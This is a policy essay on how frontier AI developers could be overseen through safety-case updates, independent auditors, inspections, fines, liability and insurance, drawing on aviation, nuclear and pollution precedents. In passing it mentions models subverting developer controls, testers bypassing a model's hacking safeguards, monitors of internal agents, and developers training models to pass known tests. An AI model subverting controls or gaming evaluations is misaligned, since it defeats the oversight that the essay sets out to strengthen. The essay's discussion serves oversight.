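A safety case describes a particular system, but developers constantly change their models by adjusting instructions, adding tools, repairing filters and continuing training. Companies would put off useful repairs if every change required a new case and a new review, but without any updates to the case, the approved model might soon have little in common with the one in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* leaves open the question of when and how to update a case after release.

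American medical regulation offers one way to handle changes made after a system is approved. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes to a medical device together with the device itself, based on a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include three parts: a description of the planned changes; a protocol for making and testing them, with the results that each change must achieve; and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without applying again. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

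For example, a company might sell software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software for a new make of scanner if the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans and does no worse for any age group. The plan could not cover detecting tumours, because that would be a new use.

A frontier developer could write a similar plan. It might allow changes to the filter and limited extra training if the new version passed the same tests as the old one. It would have to exclude new tools, internet access, communication between agents, and any large rise in capability, because each could undermine the arguments for containment. The plan should require the developer to compare every version with the one the regulator reviewed as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, if each update were allowed to add half a percentage point to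 the failure rate, ten updates could add five points.

The comparison with medical devices is weaker for side effects. Software that reads brain scans has one job, and its developer can test whether it still does that job using a fixed set of scans. Extra training that improves a frontier model's programming may also make it better at breaking into computers or more willing to cheat, so a developer would need to repeat many tests besides those of programming. A long reinforcement learning run is harder still, because the model changes throughout. The plan would have to set points at which training pauses until somebody rechecks the safety case, for instance after a certain amount of computation or whenever the model passes a test it used to fail.

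A safety case can also fail without any change to the system, because somebody discovers a flaw in the sandbox or publishes a way around the filter. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if such a discovery might invalidate the safety case. IT之家 adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to write training data or grade another model's work. If that model's safety case fails, the developer then knows which other cases relied on it.

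## Independent checks and penalties

Everyone who can veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI. An outside checker can add a judgement that the company doesn't control. The value of that judgement depends on who chooses the checker, who pays it, what it may see, whether it may publish its findings, and whether the state can overrule it.

A restaurant hygiene inspector has a reason to be lenient if the owner hires her and can replace her next year. If he shows her only the dining room, she can be honest and still miss the rats in the kitchen. If she may report only to him, customers don't learn what she found. And if the city has to accept her certificate, it has to do so even when she is wrong.

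### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had to approve the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the checking. Boeing chose and paid engineers who examined its designs and approved them on the FAA's behalf. They knew the aircraft well, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

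The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and it left MCAS out of its training requirements. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group.

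Boeing also didn't tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of the Boeing engineers working on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company, including that MCAS might activate repeatedly, but didn't pass them on to the agency.

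In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. A faulty sensor also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The *Final Committee Report*, by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that something is wrong with the rules if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in five months. It blamed regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

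Delegation was not the only problem, because the FAA also failed to act in time when it had the information it needed. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

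A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Under the law, the FAA approves each company engineer who works on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer whose managers interfere with them. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that this was an improvement, but that Boeing could still retaliate against these engineers through their pay and layoff ranking.

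An AI developer's safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers. They know the system better than any outsider, but the company sets their pay and can dismiss them. A law that relies on their judgement should therefore let them report to the regulator without asking a manager first.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories have to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 factories, 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, selected at random, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and another team repeated some of their measurements. In the second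 year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and Duflo and colleagues found that the factories they audited then reduced their emissions.

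The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them. It changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeated measurements. The auditors were also measuring a quantity that a second team could measure again a few days later.

Some of an AI auditor's work can also be checked by repeating the measurement. A second team can check whether the model on sale is the one the auditor tested, how many alerts the staff answered in time, and how many planted failures a monitor caught. But nobody can check this way whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is acceptable, so a regulator could not pay auditors for getting that judgment right.

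Random assignment would also be less effective for AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. An auditor who offends one of them may need its cooperation again within months. The central fund would be easier to copy. Developers could pay a fee to the regulator, which would hire the auditors, so that no developer could reward a favorable report with another contract.

### Random inspections in California

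Studies of government inspections are often misleading because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents. Injuries at those workplaces would probably have fallen anyway after an unusually bad year. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in a 2012 paper in *Science*. They compared 409 employers in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar employers that were eligible but not chosen.

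Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales or a company's chance of survival, though they could have missed small effects.

These results are fair evidence against the claim that inspection must cripple an industry. They are weaker evidence that inspecting AI companies would make them safer. California's inspectors knew what a dangerous machine looked like and how an employer should fix it, and injuries were common enough to measure the effect of inspections. An AI inspector could do similar work on containment, for instance by checking what a sandbox can reach or whether anyone monitors alerts at night. But even if a regulator inspected a random half of frontier developers, it might wait decades to see any effect on disasters. It would have to count smaller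 failures, such as missed alerts, and hope that they predict disasters.

### Who checks AI companies now

The European Commission has had the strongest inspection powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to the source code, and either test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has no say in who the experts are. But the Commission doesn't have to test any particular model, and its powers will give little protection if it seldom uses them.

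The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a licensed verifier to assess each of the largest developers at least every six months, but would let the developer choose the verifier. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The developer would publish a version without trade secrets and sensitive security details within 30 days. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

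The bill lists six grounds on which the department must revoke a licence:

- the verifier's plan for assessing developers is misleading
- it fails to follow the plan
- it loses its independence from the AI industry
- its methods become obsolete
- it breaks its other duties under the law
- models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards

As an exception to the last of these, a verifier keeps its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is fair, but it rewards verifiers for listing every conceivable flaw. A report with 300 recommendations protects the verifier but may obscure the three that matter, so the regulations should require verifiers to rank their recommendations by importance.

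The threat of losing their licence would also have to be the main thing keeping verifiers honest, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the job, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But a verifier could expect to lose less money by being lenient. Suppose it earns $60 million a year, $20 million of it from one developer. If a harsh report has a 30% chance of losing it that client, the average loss is $6 million a year. If a lenient report has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that ends in the loss of its licence and all its revenue, the average loss is $0.6 million a year.

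California has considered two other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. The House bill's limits on new state auditing rules could affect both bills, as well as measures in other states, such as Illinois's SB 315.

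The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the outside assessments it announced in November support its commitments under the accord.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What the public may see | What the state can do |
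|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers, before 2020 | Boeing | Nearly everything | Nothing | Refuse approval, if it learns of the problem |
| European Commission's tests | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | What the Commission decides to release | Fine the company; restrict or withdraw the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems needed for the assessment | A redacted report | Suspend the model if a catastrophe is imminent |
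| OpenAI's November agreements | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Findings, after redaction | Nothing under the agreements |

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to Zvi, Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test OpenAI's claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

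Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Even if Goodfire's research is excellent, the public should not count the company as an independent check.

The terms on publication are better than they were in the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise in July and August in which METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Under the new agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish anything it learns from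 employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics object most to the limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

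OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which the industry has no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It deserves some credit for agreeing to outside checks that no law required. But an employee who wants to report a cover-up is unlikely to use a process that alerts the company. Employees also have reason to be cautious because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly over how they shared information with an outside partner. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

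Zvi adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a serious gap, because an assessor who examined only the models would have missed the procedural failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

American nuclear law already gives inspectors the kind of access that Altman promised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the plant must give them the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can stay at one plant for only a limited number of years, so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

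AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and this is reasonable because a few lines of code may be very valuable. They can address it by controlling how information leaves the building rather than what inspectors see inside. For example, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the company's premises.

Verifiers also need access at the right time, including the right to repeat a failed test before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way round all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version.

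The developer should not see the verifier's questions in advance, because it might train its model to pass the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe a week spent questioning a chatbot or a year spent inside the company that developed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

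At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine risks across the whole company. The third goes further in the same direction. At the highest level, auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

A company might claim, for example, that its monitor watches every internal agent. In a low-level audit, auditors might test the monitor on examples and accept the company's list of agents. In a more demanding audit, they would compare the list with computing records and interview the people who run the agents. At the highest level, they would also have to be sure that the company was not running agents on machines it had hidden from them.

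Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon and consider the other two not yet feasible. OpenAI's November agreements seem to fall between the first and second levels, because they give assessors unusual access to internal models but cover only a few questions about the company.

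The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. This is a useful safeguard against companies advertising old certificates. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that perform such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the levels would also make superficial audits by those organisations easier to notice.

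### Who checks the checkers

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after its accounts proved false. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and banned them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. In 2024 the board's inspectors found significant deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors pick many risky audits, so the figure overstates the problem, but it suggests that auditors still need checking after two decades of reform.

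Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Somebody in government would still have to approve its standards and act on what auditors find. A small agency without the expertise to follow a developer's argument would have to accept the developer's conclusion. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

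Low government pay makes the shortage worse. Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn many times that. Congress has dealt with a milder version of this problem by exempting the main bank regulators from the normal pay scale, and the accounting board has paid its chair more than $600,000 a year. With a similar exemption, an AI regulator still could not match the best private offers, but it could probably recruit people who care about the work and would accept a large pay cut but not an enormous one.

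Industry can fund a regulator without controlling it. Nuclear plant operators pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees, but they cannot pick their inspectors. Fees are more troubling when the agency has to bargain for them. The FDA renegotiates its drug fees with industry every five years, and the agreements include targets for how quickly it reviews applications.

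Officials may also be lenient towards companies they hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. A strict waiting period for people leaving industry could leave a new regulator without anyone who has trained a frontier model, since nearly everyone with that experience has worked for one of a few companies. It makes more sense to hire these people, bar them from cases about their former employer, and make them wait before they return to industry.

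None of this guarantees that a regulator will resist pressure from the company it oversees. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that even after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A regulator should publish its test plans and record every contact with the company about them, so that outsiders can notice such pressure.

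### Fines and orders

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a safety test brings a release forward and earns an extra $200 million, and the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine has to be more than $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are at most $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation would have to continue for almost three years to cost a developer $1 billion. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million about every ten minutes. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defies one could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty executives can't pass on to shareholders. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover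 or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the same developer would be up to $1.5 billion.

An order to stop using a model can cost a company more than any of these fines, and it also removes the danger. But officials may hesitate to issue one because it would also hurt customers who depend on the model. The penalties should therefore include something between a small fine and a shutdown, such as a ban on new training runs until an auditor confirms that the company has fixed the problem.

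In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company surrender any profits from risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Surrendering profits is a weaker penalty than it sounds, because a company that loses its gains only when caught still comes out ahead on average.

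The attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News. He also says the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company is not transparent enough. If he is right, fines of any size would not solve the problem without better inspection, because a regulator cannot penalize violations it doesn't discover.

### Liability and its limits

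Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every care. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product and make its manufacturer strictly liable for harm that defects cause to individuals. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove one.

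This makes sense because the developer knows more than the victim. But only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the rules, so Hugging Face could not have used them. They also cover only products that a manufacturer has put on the market or into service, which would probably exclude OpenAI's research model.

A deeper problem is that no company can pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance, preventing $5 billion of expected harm a year (0.5% of $1 trillion), so society would want the company to buy it. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $500 million a year (0.5% of $100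 billion). A company that cared only about money would refuse, even if it knew the courts would hold it fully liable.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes correcting this with punitive damages in smaller cases. When a company causes modest harm in a way that could have led to a disaster too large for it to compensate, it would also pay for that risk. In the example, the company could never pay for $900 billion of the harm, which averages out to $9 billion a year before it buys the safeguard. If three smaller incidents a year reached court, each would carry about $3 billion in punitive damages.

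Weil's idea would make companies take near misses seriously, and the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious case to apply it to. But a court would have to estimate the 1%, which experts cannot do reliably, and the method works only if a dangerous system causes a smaller incident before a large one.

### Insurers as regulators

Some supporters of liability would require developers to carry insurance. With its own money at stake, the insurer would set conditions, inspect the company and charge more for risky behaviour, without waiting for Congress. This worked for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers and refused to insure unsafe ones.

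In America's nuclear industry, private insurance covers the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and then every reactor operator has to contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Each operator can therefore lose money if another is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to report one another's lapses, though competitors might use the inspections to learn secrets or coordinate prices.

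However, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the limit of its policy. If it has promised to pay up to $5 billion, it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $1 trillion. Its inspectors would have good reason to prevent another Hugging Face attack, but no extra reason to prevent an attack 1,000 times worse.

Insurers also struggle to set prices without data on past claims, so they may refuse to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle what existing policies cover and to require frontier developers seeking public contracts to buy insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

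The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers generally do less to reduce risk than their supporters claim, because raising the premium or excluding the risk is often cheaper than inspecting the customer. For example, many insurers that covered hacking spent years asking customers little more than a short list of questions. After ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020, they began to require basic protections such as a second login step. Insurers could learn from claims for minor AI failures in the same way, but a regulator has to set the rules for catastrophic failures before there are any claims.
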